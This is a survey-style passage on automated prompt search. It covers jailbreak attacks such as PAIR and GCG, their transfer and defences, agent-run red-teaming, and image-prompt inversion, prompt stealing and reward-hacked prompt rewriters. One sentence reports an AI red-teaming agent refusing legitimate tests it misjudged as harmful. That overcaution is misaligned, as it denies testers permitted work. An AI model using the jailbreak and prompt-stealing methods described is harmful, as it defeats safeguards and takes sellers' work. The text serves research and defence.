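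*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attacks or models rest on success rates that aren't comparable. PAIR's 88% success rate is good evidence that Vicuna was easy to jailbreak, since Llama-3-70B, a judge with different errors, also gave a high figure (69%). The 88% is much weaker evidence that PAIR is a better attack than GCG.

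### Transfer and filters

PAIR's prompts generally transferred better than GCG's. The table gives the percentage of prompts that worked on a model they weren't made for.

| Prompts found by | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 65 | – | 44 |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 52 | 27 | 25 |
| GCG on Vicuna | 57 | 4 | 4 |

GCG did well only on GPT-3.5, whose answers Vicuna had been trained to imitate. None of the three sets of prompts worked more than 2% of the time on Llama-2 or the two Claude models.

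Chao and colleagues think readable prompts transfer better because they work through their meaning. Models trained on similar text interpret a sentence in similar ways, so they may also share the weakness it exploits. Gibberish may depend more on the exact numbers inside one model. Angell and colleagues found some support for this explanation in 20 open models. Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between models that represented harmless prompts in very similar ways, and the jailbreaks that worked most reliably on one model were the most likely to work on another. But the study didn't compare readable prompts with gibberish, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

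Readable prompts also pass filters that flag improbable text. Chao and colleagues tested the perplexity filter from Jain and colleagues' study and another defence, SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of a prompt, randomly changes 10% of the characters in each, and bases its response on the answers to all ten. Success rates are in percent.

| Attack and target | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
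|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna | 88 | 81 | 39 |
| GCG on Vicuna | 56 | 3 | 5 |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 48 | 40 | 25 |
| PAIR on GPT-3.5 | 51 | 17 | 10 |

The filter stopped nearly all of GCG's prompts on Vicuna but few of PAIR's, because PAIR's prompts are statistically similar to ordinary prose. This explanation doesn't account for GPT-3.5, which was an exception. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in a prompt, worked better against PAIR than the filter did. It was still less effective against PAIR than against GCG, because a sentence with a few typing errors mostly keeps its meaning, while GCG's suffixes depend on exact tokens.

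A defence that checks a prompt's content has a better chance of stopping PAIR. In *JailbreakBench*, Erase-and-Check deleted parts of each prompt and used Llama Guard to inspect what remained. It cut PAIR's success rate from 69% to 0% on Vicuna and from 34% to 1% on GPT-4. All these tests reused prompts found on the undefended models, so an attacker who searched for prompts against the defended model would probably do better.

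### Agent-run red-teaming

By 2026 there were dozens of attacks of this kind, and a red team could spend much of its time choosing and configuring them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a toolkit from the security firm Dreadnode that gives this work to an AI agent. A person states in plain language what to test, and the agent then chooses from more than 45 attacks and 130 scorers, runs them, and sorts the results by severity.

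In their demonstration, the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout on 68 goals, using three attack methods. One was TAP, which builds on PAIR by trying several revisions at each step and dropping the weak ones. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, without anyone writing code.

Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, which matches 573 "findings" from the 674 attacks. However, their breakdown lists 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. At least 152 of the findings must therefore have been refusals, and 152 is also the number of low-severity findings. The rate also counts attacks, not goals, so it isn't comparable with PAIR's figures.

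They acknowledge that the agent can misread a goal or choose a poor strategy, that its scorers make mistakes, and that no catalogue of attacks is complete. They haven't compared its choices with those of human experts, and a full assessment would take days. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda adds that the agent sometimes refuses to set up legitimate tests because the model behind it classifies them as harmful. Partly for this reason, the demonstration used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which served as both attacker and judge. Dheekonda also says that skilled people are still better at long-range planning and at attacks with few precedents.

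PAIR starts from scratch on every new request, even if it has just found an approach that works on the same target. Researchers at Capital One built a system that reuses what it learned from earlier requests, according to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*. It draws on public collections of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics, which allow trillions of combinations. A small neural network with around 2,200 parameters predicts which combinations will succeed and learns from the judge's verdict after each attempt.

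It more than doubled the success rate of random combinations on three open-weight models over 10,000 attempts. After 10,000 practice attempts, it also found a jailbreak for nearly every request in HarmBench, but with up to 150 attempts per request. Each run of 10,000 attempts took 70 to 120 GPU hours. The researchers didn't test any closed models.

These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, and Help Net Security warns against drawing conclusions from it about frontier systems. The newest target in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B, is also from 2025 and much smaller. PAIR's 20% success rate on Qwen3-8B shows that this kind of search could still work despite safety training, even with only nine answers per request and a fairly strict judge.

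## PRISM: the jailbreak loop used to describe images

PAIR's loop can work on any target model whose output a judge can score. In March 2024, He and colleagues used it to find prompts for image models. Their system, PRISM (Prompt Refinement and Iterative Sampling Mechanism), starts from one or more reference pictures and searches for a prompt that makes an image model reproduce their subject or style. Alexander Robey, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas worked on both PAIR and PRISM, and their PRISM co-author Zico Kolter had worked on GCG. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and the team revised it that August.

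### The search

Like PAIR, PRISM runs N separate streams of K rounds each. A round goes as follows:

1. PRISM picks one of the reference pictures at random.
2. The proposer, a vision-language model, looks at the picture and writes a prompt.
3. An image model generates one new picture from that prompt.
4. The judge, also a vision-language model, scores how similar the two pictures are, from 0 to 10.
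5. The prompt, both pictures and the score go into the stream's history, which the proposer reads before it writes the next prompt.

After the last round, PRISM takes the highest-scoring prompts from all the streams, rescores them against every reference picture, and returns the one with the best total. The main experiments used GPT-4V as both proposer and judge, and SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, as the image model.

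The proposer's instructions have the same parts as PAIR's, and its replies again contain a comment on what to improve and a new prompt. For objects, the instructions are to describe the object but leave out the background, lighting and pose, so that a user can add a different scene.

PRISM's goal is a version of the general formula:

y* = argmax over y of Σᵢ E[ D(x, xᵢ) ], where x ~ G(y)

Here G is the image model, xᵢ is a reference picture and D is the judge's similarity score. The sum runs over all the reference pictures.

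PAIR can stop at the first successful jailbreak, but a generated image can almost always be brought a little closer to the original, so PRISM uses its whole budget before choosing a prompt. The second scoring matters because each prompt's first score comes from a single comparison. Suppose three photos show the same dog on grass, on a sofa and on a beach. A prompt that mentions grass might score 9 against the first photo but 5 and 4 against the others, for an average of 6. A prompt that describes only the dog might score 8, 7 and 7, for an average of 7.3. Only the second scoring, which uses all three photos, would show that the prompt describing only the dog is better.

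For objects, He and colleagues used N = 10 and K = 4, which takes 40 calls each to the proposer, the image model and the judge, or 120 in total. If five prompts reach the second scoring and there are five reference photos, PRISM needs up to 25 more pictures and 25 more judgments, for a total of up to 170 calls. One search took about 15 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for PEZ. Replacing GPT-4V with the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini cut the search time to 11 minutes and gave almost equally good prompts.

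### Results on objects

He et al. tested PRISM on DreamBooth, a set of 30 everyday objects with four to six photos each. They combined each of PRISM's descriptions with 25 scenes and measured the CLIP similarity between the generated pictures and the reference photos. Since the scenes differ from the photos, even a perfect copy of the object would score below 1.

The PRISM paper compares PRISM with PEZ, CLIP-Interrogator, BLIP-2 and Textual Inversion. BLIP-2 is an ordinary captioning model that also supplied the captions for CLIP-Interrogator. Textual Inversion trains a soft prompt, in effect a new made-up word for the object. The last column gives the share of prompts that DALL-E 2's safety filter still blocked after five tries.

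| Method | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL-Turbo | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Blocked by DALL-E 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.743 | 0.770 | 0.734 | 0.734 | 6.9 |
| CLIP-Interrogator | 0.733 | 0.756 | 0.711 | 0.619 | 13.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.706 | 0.729 | 0.707 | 0.655 | 6.9 |
| PEZ | 0.709 | 0.722 | 0.676 | 0.618 | 16.7 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.707 | 0.771 | – | – | – |

PRISM's lead is small on the open models and large on DALL-E 3, even though its search used only SDXL-Turbo. Textual Inversion matched it on SDXL-Turbo but, like other soft prompts, can't be transferred to DALL-E. All the requests were for harmless objects, so prompts were blocked either by mistake or because the search had picked up unsuitable words. PRISM did no better than plain captions at avoiding blocks.

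PRISM's prompts were also more readable. He and colleagues' measurements with the language model Mistral 7B convert to a perplexity of about 32 for PRISM, 80 for BLIP-2 and 490 for PEZ. BLIP-2 writes clear captions, such as "a painting of a river with boats and trees". Its worse score probably reflects their length, since a short text gives the language model little context for predicting the next word. When He and colleagues limited PRISM to 16 tokens, its perplexity rose to about 99.

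The same limit makes the comparison with PEZ fairer, since PEZ used 16 tokens. In this test, which used GPT-4o-mini, PRISM's similarity on SDXL-Turbo fell from 0.768 to 0.745, while PEZ scored 0.722. About half of PRISM's advantage over PEZ therefore came from its longer prompts.

However, PRISM's long descriptions made its pictures match the requested scene less well than BLIP-2's on all four image models, and less well than PEZ's on the two open ones. He and colleagues suggest limiting prompt length more strictly. They also acknowledge that PRISM misses details of unusual objects, such as a particular toy, which methods that retrain the image model capture better.

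In *DSH-Bench*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well CLIP similarity and other automatic measures match people's judgments of whether two pictures show the same object. Kendall's tau was about 0.41 for CLIP and 0.68 for a vision-language model they trained on human ratings of this question. A gap as large as the one on DALL-E 3 is probably real, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are weak evidence of what a person would see.

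He and colleagues also applied PRISM to paintings, using three works per artist. Its prompts often identified the period and sometimes the painter, and described brushwork and colours. The researchers showed examples of these results but did not score them.

### Recovering the prompt behind one picture

With a single reference picture, the task becomes prompt inversion, which means finding a prompt that reproduces the whole image, including its background and style. He et al. took 100 pictures from DiffusionDB, a public collection of images that people made with Stable Diffusion. The table shows CLIP similarity to the original.

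| Method | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL-Turbo | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.749 | 0.776 | 0.741 | 0.767 |
| CLIP-Interrogator | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.761 | 0.719 |
| PEZ | 0.746 | 0.726 | 0.616 | 0.635 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.687 | 0.695 |

CLIP-Interrogator beat PRISM on three of the four models. He and colleagues attribute this to its close fit to Stable Diffusion, which generated the test pictures. That is a good explanation for the first column, where the gap is largest, but CLIP-Interrogator also won on DALL-E 2, which belongs to a different family. Choosing its phrases by CLIP score also helps it, because that score resembles the measure in the table. However, DALL-E 2 blocked 17% of CLIP-Interrogator's prompts and only 2% of PRISM's. For a Stable Diffusion user who doesn't mind a long list of phrases, CLIP-Interrogator was the better tool, and it took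 41 seconds.

Williams and colleagues found that PRISM's prompts came closest to the original wording, even with a limit of 20 tokens. The similarity in meaning was 0.440 for PRISM, 0.397 for the BLIP-2 captions and 0.346 for PEZ. Three of the four authors had worked on PRISM, so the test wasn't independent. One original prompt asked for a friendly goblin covered in branches and moss, in the style of three named artists. PRISM recovered the goblin, the branches and a forest background, but not the artists.

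Even the exact original prompt wouldn't reliably reproduce a picture, because a diffusion model's output also depends on the random noise it starts from. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore recovers both the prompt and the noise. This gives a closer copy, but the recovered noise helps only users who can set the model's starting noise.

### How much the loop adds

GPT-4V can write a good prompt without any search. Given the same instructions and one attempt, it scored 0.757 on objects, compared with 0.770 for PRISM. He and colleagues separated the parts of PRISM in a further test on single pictures, with SDXL-Turbo as the image model:

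| Method | Prompts tried | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, one attempt | 1 | 0.756 |
| 30 separate attempts, judge picks the best | 30 | 0.769 |
| 30 separate attempts, with second scoring | 30 | 0.771 |
| Six streams of five rounds, judge picks the best | 30 | 0.771 |
| Six streams of five rounds, with second scoring (PRISM) | 30 | 0.776 |

For images, PRISM gained 0.020 over a single attempt. About three quarters of that gain (0.015) came from writing 30 separate prompts and choosing carefully among them. Revising prompts in response to feedback added only 0.005.

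Feedback may still reduce the number of attempts needed. A single stream of five rounds scored 0.770, nearly as much as 30 separate attempts. Without a test of five separate attempts, it isn't clear how much of this result is due to feedback. An earlier method that revised prompts repeatedly without a judge scored 0.720, below one attempt by GPT-4V. Its instructions were different too, but the result suggests that revision alone doesn't reliably improve a prompt.

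Adding streams improved the results steadily, while adding rounds helped less consistently. He et al. advise against using more than five rounds on a small budget. They found that more streams worked better for common subjects, such as an ordinary dog, and more rounds worked better for rare and complicated ones. The reason may be that the proposer can describe a familiar subject well on the first try but needs feedback on its mistakes to describe an unfamiliar one.

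The judge's scores rose much more than CLIP similarity did. In the first round, the most common scores were 0 and 1, whereas the final prompts mostly scored 7 or 8. The scores rose partly because PRISM selects the prompts that the judge scores highest, but GPT-4V may also detect improvements that CLIP misses. When He and colleagues used CLIP as the judge, the selected prompts for objects often mentioned irrelevant surroundings, such as green grass, and left out the object's colour.

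*PromptEvolver* repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models. Its baseline generated 60 prompts at once with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL and kept the best. The full method spread 60 prompts over several generations, with Qwen3-VL combining and editing the better ones given the target picture. When CLIP similarity guided the search, evolution raised it from 0.79 to 0.83 on everyday photos. On DreamSim, a measure designed to match human judgments of similarity, the same prompts scored about 0.01 below the baseline on all five image collections. This gap looks like mild overoptimisation, and it disappeared when DreamSim guided the search.

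People preferred the evolved prompt's reconstruction to the baseline's in 521 of 956 comparisons (54.5%). The difference is statistically significant, but if the baseline is nearly as good, many users won't need the longer search. The baseline also matched or beat the older methods, including PEZ and CLIP-Interrogator, on most measures. A better vision-language model has thus done more for prompt inversion than a better search procedure.

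### Prompt stealing

Some people sell image prompts on marketplaces such as PromptBase, where buyers see sample pictures but not the text. Anyone who can recover the prompt from a sample can use or resell it without paying. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2023), the first study of the problem, found that an attack must recover both the subject and the modifiers, the added phrases about style, lighting or quality. Its system, PromptStealer, used a captioning model for the subject and a classifier for the modifiers (*Securing AI Systems*, 2025).

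*PromptMiner* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also handles the two parts separately but adds a search to each. It needs only black-box access to an image model. It first uses reinforcement learning to adjust a captioning model until its description of the subject produces a picture close to the target. It then adapts fuzz testing, which finds software bugs by making many small changes to an input. A vision-language model edits the prompt, often by adding modifiers, and the best versions stay in a pool for further edits. Other researchers had already used fuzz testing to write jailbreaks.

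Li and colleagues report a CLIP similarity of up to 0.958 when they knew which model had made the picture. They also tested 50 DiffusionDB pictures without knowing the model, searching on a substitute instead. In the table, perceptual difference (LPIPS) measures how much the pictures' visual features differ, so lower is better. Similarity of wording measures how close the recovered prompt is in meaning to the original.

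| Method | CLIP similarity | Perceptual difference | Similarity of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMiner | 0.863 | 0.622 | 0.545 |
| CLIP-Interrogator | 0.803 | 0.628 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o | 0.782 | 0.627 | 0.544 |
| PromptStealer | 0.754 | 0.643 | 0.542 |
| BLIP | 0.753 | 0.659 | 0.365 |

PromptMiner was clearly ahead only on CLIP similarity, the measure its search maximises. On the other two measures, it was practically level with GPT-4o, which wrote a prompt directly from the picture. The test was also easier than it sounds, because DiffusionDB's pictures all come from Stable Diffusion. The evidence for PromptMiner is better on pictures from a known model, where it usually led on perceptual difference too. In a user study of 30 cases, people also rated its pictures as the most similar to the targets.

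A thief doesn't need the exact wording if another prompt gives the same look. Buyers usually want a style they can apply to their own subjects, so *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) distinguishes recovering one picture's prompt from extracting a reusable template from several pictures in the same style. Extracting a template is essentially what PRISM does with paintings. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tested its method on prompts from commercial marketplaces, with the sellers' consent, and found that the recovered prompts still worked well when the subject changed.

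Sellers have few good defences. Li and colleagues tried altering the sample pictures with random noise, small shifts of image patches or a visible text watermark. The watermark was the most effective, lowering PromptMiner's CLIP similarity from 0.911 to 0.887. All three changes leave the content and style visible, and a seller can't hide those without spoiling the advertisement.

The same methods have legitimate uses. *PROVE* (2026) lists prompt engineering, checking watermarks, and tracing which model or data an image came from.

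### Models that accept reference pictures

By 2026, many image models let a user supply reference pictures directly. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tests several that accept more than one picture, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2. A PRISM prompt is mostly unnecessary for copying an object with such a model, because a photo contains details that a description leaves out.

Hu and colleagues scored how well 19 methods preserve an object in a new picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's Nano Banana scored 0.439 and FLUX.1 Kontext 0.424, both working from a reference picture, while Textual Inversion scored 0.109. Textual Inversion ran on the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5, so part of the gap is due to the image model. They didn't test PRISM, but PRISM had only matched Textual Inversion on SDXL-Turbo, so it would probably score well below Nano Banana and Kontext. All the methods did worse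 on objects with fine detail, such as book covers.

The text prompt still matters when a user combines several pictures, because it has to specify what the model should take from each. *AutoRef* (Oshima, Onoda and colleagues, 2026) used an AI coding agent to improve the program that links an image model to a reasoning model. In the resulting system, GPT-5.5 processes the reference pictures and rewrites the user's request to state which picture supplies the person, the clothing or the background. The system then generates two images, lists faults in the better one, generates a third from a revised prompt, and keeps the best of the three.

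They tested it on tasks with four reference pictures, using the small open model FLUX.2 klein 4B and a vision-language model as judge. The user's original request scored 5.72 out of 10. Rewriting it raised the score to 6.91 with a single picture, and the full system reached 7.37. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 7.20 with the original requests. Human raters preferred the full system's pictures 70% of the time and the unaided model's 17% of the time.

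As in PRISM's test, most of the improvement came from having a capable model write the prompt, and the loop added less. Unlike in PRISM, the prompt assigns a role to each picture, and the pictures show what the objects look like. Oshima and colleagues applied their system only to open models, so the gain for the strongest commercial ones may be smaller. Still, in *VIF-Bench* (2026), the commercial model Nano Banana Pro scored 8.27 for consistency with the reference pictures but only 5.67 for following visual instructions, and no other model scored higher on instructions.

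A written description is still useful with services that accept only text, and for people who want to edit a style in words or reuse it on another model.

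## Promptist and Qwen-Image-2.0: models trained to rewrite image prompts

PRISM takes about 15 minutes to find a prompt for one object and has to start over for the next. A rewriter is a model trained in advance to turn a user's short prompt into one that the image model handles better. Training it takes a lot of compute, but each new prompt then needs only one pass through the rewriter, so a service can run it on every request.

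The general formula looked for the best single prompt, y*. Training a rewriter instead looks for the weights θ that do best on average over many users' prompts:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[ s(u, x) ], where y ~ Rθ(u) and x ~ G(y)

Here u is the user's prompt, Rθ is the rewriter with weights θ, y is the rewritten prompt, and x is the picture that the image model G makes from y. PRISM could compare each picture with a reference picture, but a rewriter's user supplies only a few words, so the score s has to measure how well the picture matches those words.

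### Promptist's two training stages

In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (December 2022), Hao, Chi and colleagues introduced Promptist, a model that rewrites prompts for Stable Diffusion. They built it from GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters.

The first stage needed pairs of plain and improved prompts. People had published many elaborate prompts on Lexica, an online gallery, but not the plain requests behind them. Hao and colleagues therefore worked backwards. They collected 90,000 elaborate prompts and made four plainer versions of each, which gave 360,000 pairs. One of the originals was "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv". Its plainer versions were:

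- the description of the wolf without the style words
- the description with only some of the style words
- a rewording of the description by an OpenAI language model
- a rewording of the whole prompt by the same model.

GPT-2 learned to predict the elaborate prompt from each plain one. Hao and colleagues stopped this supervised stage slightly early, so that the model would still try other wordings in the next stage.

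Imitation can't make a rewriter much better than the prompts it copies. The second stage used reinforcement learning, which needs only plain prompts and a reward. The same method can also train attackers if given a different reward. The plain prompts were 600,000 user prompts from DiffusionDB, 600,000 photo captions from the COCO dataset, and 40,000 object names. For each one, the rewriter wrote a new prompt, Stable Diffusion generated three pictures from it, and two automatic scorers graded them. Training then made high-scoring rewrites more probable. The supervised stage took three hours on four GPUs, and the reinforcement learning took two and a half days on 32.

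### The reward

reward = aesthetic gain + min(20 × CLIP similarity − 5.6, 0) − 0.2 × log(p / p₀)

The aesthetic gain is how much higher pictures made from the rewritten prompt score than pictures made from the user's own prompt. The score comes from a small predictor built on CLIP and trained on people's ratings of photographs.

The CLIP similarity compares the new picture with the user's original words, not with the rewritten prompt. The reward term based on it is zero at a similarity of 0.28 or more and negative below that, so a closer match above 0.28 adds nothing. Suppose the similarity is 0.26 and the aesthetic gain is 0.8. The similarity term is 20 × 0.26 − 5.6 = −0.4, and the reward before the last term is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. At a similarity of 0.30 it would be 0.8, and at 0.24 it would be zero. Below the threshold, losing 0.01 of similarity lowers the reward as much as losing 0.2 of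 aesthetic score. A rewrite can therefore drop part of the request and still get a good reward if the picture is attractive enough.

The last term penalises drift from the supervised model. p is the probability the rewriter now gives the rewrite, and p₀ is the probability the supervised model gave it. If training has made the rewrite ten times as probable, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty is 0.46, which turns the reward of 0.4 into −0.06. Hao and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimisation. They also varied the maximum length of the rewrites, because long ones sometimes produced attractive but misleading pictures.

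### Promptist's scores

Hao and colleagues tested Promptist on 256 DiffusionDB prompts held out from training. The human-engineered prompts are the users' full originals, including style words.

| Prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity to the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| User's plain prompt | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Human-engineered | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Supervised stage only | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Promptist | 6.26 | 0.26 |

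The supervised stage produced most of the aesthetic gain (0.68 of 0.79). Reinforcement learning helped more on COCO's photo captions, which look less like Lexica prompts, than on DiffusionDB. It increased the improvement in reward from 0.28 to 0.48 on COCO and from 0.29 to 0.36 on DiffusionDB.

The same aesthetic predictor was used to train and test Promptist, which favours Promptist, so three people also ranked pictures. They generally preferred Promptist's pictures to those from the plain prompts, with a smaller advantage over those from human-engineered prompts. They judged attractiveness, so their rankings don't show whether Promptist kept the user's meaning.

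### Stock endings and lost meaning

Promptist mostly leaves the user's words unchanged and adds style words after them. It added "digital painting", "concept art" and "illustration", among others, to "The roof is wet from the rain", although the user might have wanted a photograph. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the Lexica prompts, most of which name an artist and many of which describe portraits.

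The endings also became repetitive. In *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several rewriters produce 16 versions of each prompt and measured how much the versions differed, with 0 meaning no difference. When they trained with ImageReward, a model of human preferences, the supervised rewriter scored 0.14 and Promptist's method scored only 0.02.

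They then built a rule that appends Promptist's most common endings to any prompt. On very short prompts, the rule scored slightly higher than Promptist on all four image models that neither had been tuned for, though some of the gaps were within the margin of error. On photo captions, Promptist scored higher, with an ImageReward of 0.70 against the rule's 0.59. Hao and colleagues had also tried fixed endings, using tags popular with human prompt writers. On photo captions, the best group of tags earned a reward of −0.20, compared with 0.10 for Promptist. Promptist's training had evidently found better endings than the popular ones, but much of what it found could be reduced to a short list.

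In principle, the drift penalty should preserve variety, because the rewriter that maximises the penalised reward would spread its probability over many good rewrites. Promptist's training did not produce such a rewriter. Yun and colleagues' method, PAG, trains for that spread directly by making each rewrite's probability depend on its reward. With ImageReward, it raised both variety (0.29) and reward (0.83).

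Loss of meaning is a more serious problem than repetition. *VisualPrompter* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) split each user prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object is present, and had a vision-language model answer them from the picture. The accuracy figures below are averages over four image models and two sets of prompts, and the aesthetic scores over three image models.

| Method | Questions answered "yes" (%) | Aesthetic score |
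|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 78.4 | 5.52 |
| Promptist | 76.2 | 6.01 |
| NeuroPrompts | 74.6 | 6.21 |
| BeautifulPrompt | 53.5 | 6.14 |
| VisualPrompter | 83.0 | 5.81 |

Promptist, NeuroPrompts and BeautifulPrompt are prompt rewriters trained with reinforcement learning. All three made the pictures more attractive and less accurate. Promptist lost little accuracy, but BeautifulPrompt often left out important parts of the request.

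VisualPrompter needs no training. It generates a picture from the user's prompt, checks which elements are missing, and expands only those parts of the prompt. Its lead in accuracy is partly due to its search using the same kind of questions as the test. When Wu and colleagues added NeuroPrompts' style words to VisualPrompter's prompts, the aesthetic score rose to 6.24 but accuracy fell noticeably. They conclude that training on aesthetic scores may reward superficial features at the expense of meaning. *POET* (2025) similarly notes that its aesthetics rewriter sometimes matched the user's text less well than its general one.

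Newer scorers, trained on people's choices between pictures, also have biases. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that one of them, HPSv2, favours bright light, rich detail and vivid colours, and that an image-repair model trained on it overdid all three. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) found that HPSv2's successor, HPSv3, gave deliberately blurred or grainy photographs lower scores than clean pictures even when the prompt asked for these effects. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports a bias towards attractive faces in such preference models, but no clear pattern in the kind of aesthetic predictor that Promptist used.

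*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such failures to the fact that each reward measures only one part of what makes a picture good, so training can improve that part while making the rest worse. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, combining several scorers reduced the biases. For training image models, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also adds a score for requested content and penalties for unwanted additions and known ways of cheating the reward.

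### Qwen-Image-2.0's prompt enhancer

By 2026, developers were building rewriters into their image products. Qwen-Image-2.0, an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepts prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens and can draw text-heavy posters, slides and comics. Few users will write out the whole layout of a poster. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (May 2026) describes a rewriter called the Prompt Enhancer that does it for them. The rewriter has 9 billion parameters, nearly 80 times as many as Promptist.

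The Qwen team also made its training pairs backwards, but from detailed descriptions of pictures instead of people's elaborate prompts:

1. A language model sorts each description into one of four types: general, portrait, text or complex text.
2. The system picks some ways of degrading that type of description at random. They include making it more colloquial and removing the lighting, texture, layout or background.
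3. Applying them produces a short prompt like one a user might write.
4. The system records the same steps in reverse, as a line of reasoning that leads from the short prompt back to the full description.

In an invented example, the description might be of a red enamel kettle on a gas stove, with white tiles behind it and morning light from a window on the left. The degraded prompt could be "red kettle on a stove". The reasoning would then be that the picture needs a material for the kettle, a background and a light source.

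These pairs teach the rewriter to describe a scene, which should make it less dependent on stock style words than Promptist. But the rewriter can't infer from "red kettle on a stove" that it is morning. It can only learn to add plausible details, and some of them will be wrong for a particular user.

After this supervised stage, the team trained the rewriter with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the GEPA comparison. The rewriter writes several versions of a prompt, and an image generator whose weights are frozen makes pictures from them. A multimodal model scores the pictures for visual consistency and aesthetic quality, and fixed rules check the prompt's text. Since the generator doesn't change, any improvement has to come from the prompts.

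The Qwen-Image-2.0 report shows the gain from its Prompt Enhancer with example pictures rather than scores. The examples include the Mona Lisa as a Japanese print and a partly filled 4×4 sudoku. The sudoku suits a rewriter because a language model can work out which digits go where before the image model draws anything. Because the developers chose the examples, the examples don't show how often the Prompt Enhancer makes a picture better or worse.

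### Changing the reward, the image model or the rewriter

Three other projects do report scores. Tencent's *PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a different reward, based on how well a picture follows the prompt on 24 points, such as counting, negation and which colour belongs to which object. One of its example prompts is for beef noodles without scallions, which involves the same negation problem as the party with no cake.

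The supervised stage used 485,119 examples. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote several rewrites of each short prompt, and professional annotators compared the resulting images to choose the best rewrite. A 7-billion-parameter rewriter was then trained with reinforcement learning, using Tencent's HunyuanImage 2.1 as the frozen image generator.

Accuracy rose by an average of 5.1 points over the 24 categories. It rose by 15.0 points for counting and 17.2 for impossible scenes, but fell by 0.7 for text placement and 0.9 for interactions without contact. The test used the same 24 categories as the training reward, so the gain on other measures could be smaller. Still, these categories measure how well an image matches the user's request much more directly than an aesthetic score does.

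In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the image model together with the rewriter. They found that image models already tuned by reinforcement learning can become too dependent on the wording of their training prompts. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions.

| Image model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
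| Stable Diffusion 3, without this tuning | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Tuned with DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Tuned with FlowGRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PromptRL | 0.94 | 0.97 |

An ordinary language model wrote the new prompts for the first three rows. Its rewrites kept the meaning of the original prompts, but they improved results only for the untuned model and worsened them for both tuned ones. Tuning an image model can therefore make a rewriter that used to improve its results worsen them instead.

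PromptRL avoids this by making eight pictures for every training prompt, two from the original wording and six from rewrites. The rewriter learns from the scores of those six, and the image model learns from all eight. Without the two originals, the image model's score on unrewritten prompts dropped from 0.94 to 0.83. PromptRL started from FLUX.1-dev, which scores 0.66 on GenEval. An earlier method that trained only a rewriter had raised that score to 0.76, so most of PromptRL's gain probably comes from changing the image model. PromptRL trained on GenEval-style prompts with GenEval's own score as the reward, so its GenEval score of 0.97 is a poor guide to its performance on other kinds of prompt. It also requires the image model's weights, whereas the other rewriters can work with image models their developers can't change.

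Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *APE*, tested whether a much smaller rewriter would be good enough. Their Agentic Prompt Enhancer (unrelated to Automatic Prompt Engineer, despite the shared initials) can split the job into three parts. A router decides which aspects of the picture need more detail, separate rewriters expand them, and a composer combines everything into one prompt. The table shows the percentage of points earned on UniGenBench, averaged over four image models. The Agentic Prompt Enhancer is the trained version of Qwen3-4B.

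| Rewriter | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 59.7 | 63.8 |
| Agentic Prompt Enhancer | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5 | 83.8 |

A model with 4 billion parameters made results much worse before training, but after training it matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used the same three-part process. On one image model, Z-Image-turbo, splitting the job raised the score on short prompts from 72.2 to 77.2, supervised training raised it to 82.3, and reinforcement learning added only 1.2 points. A rewriter helps little when the user has already described the picture in detail. On long prompts, the trained rewriter gained less than a point and Gemini made the results worse.

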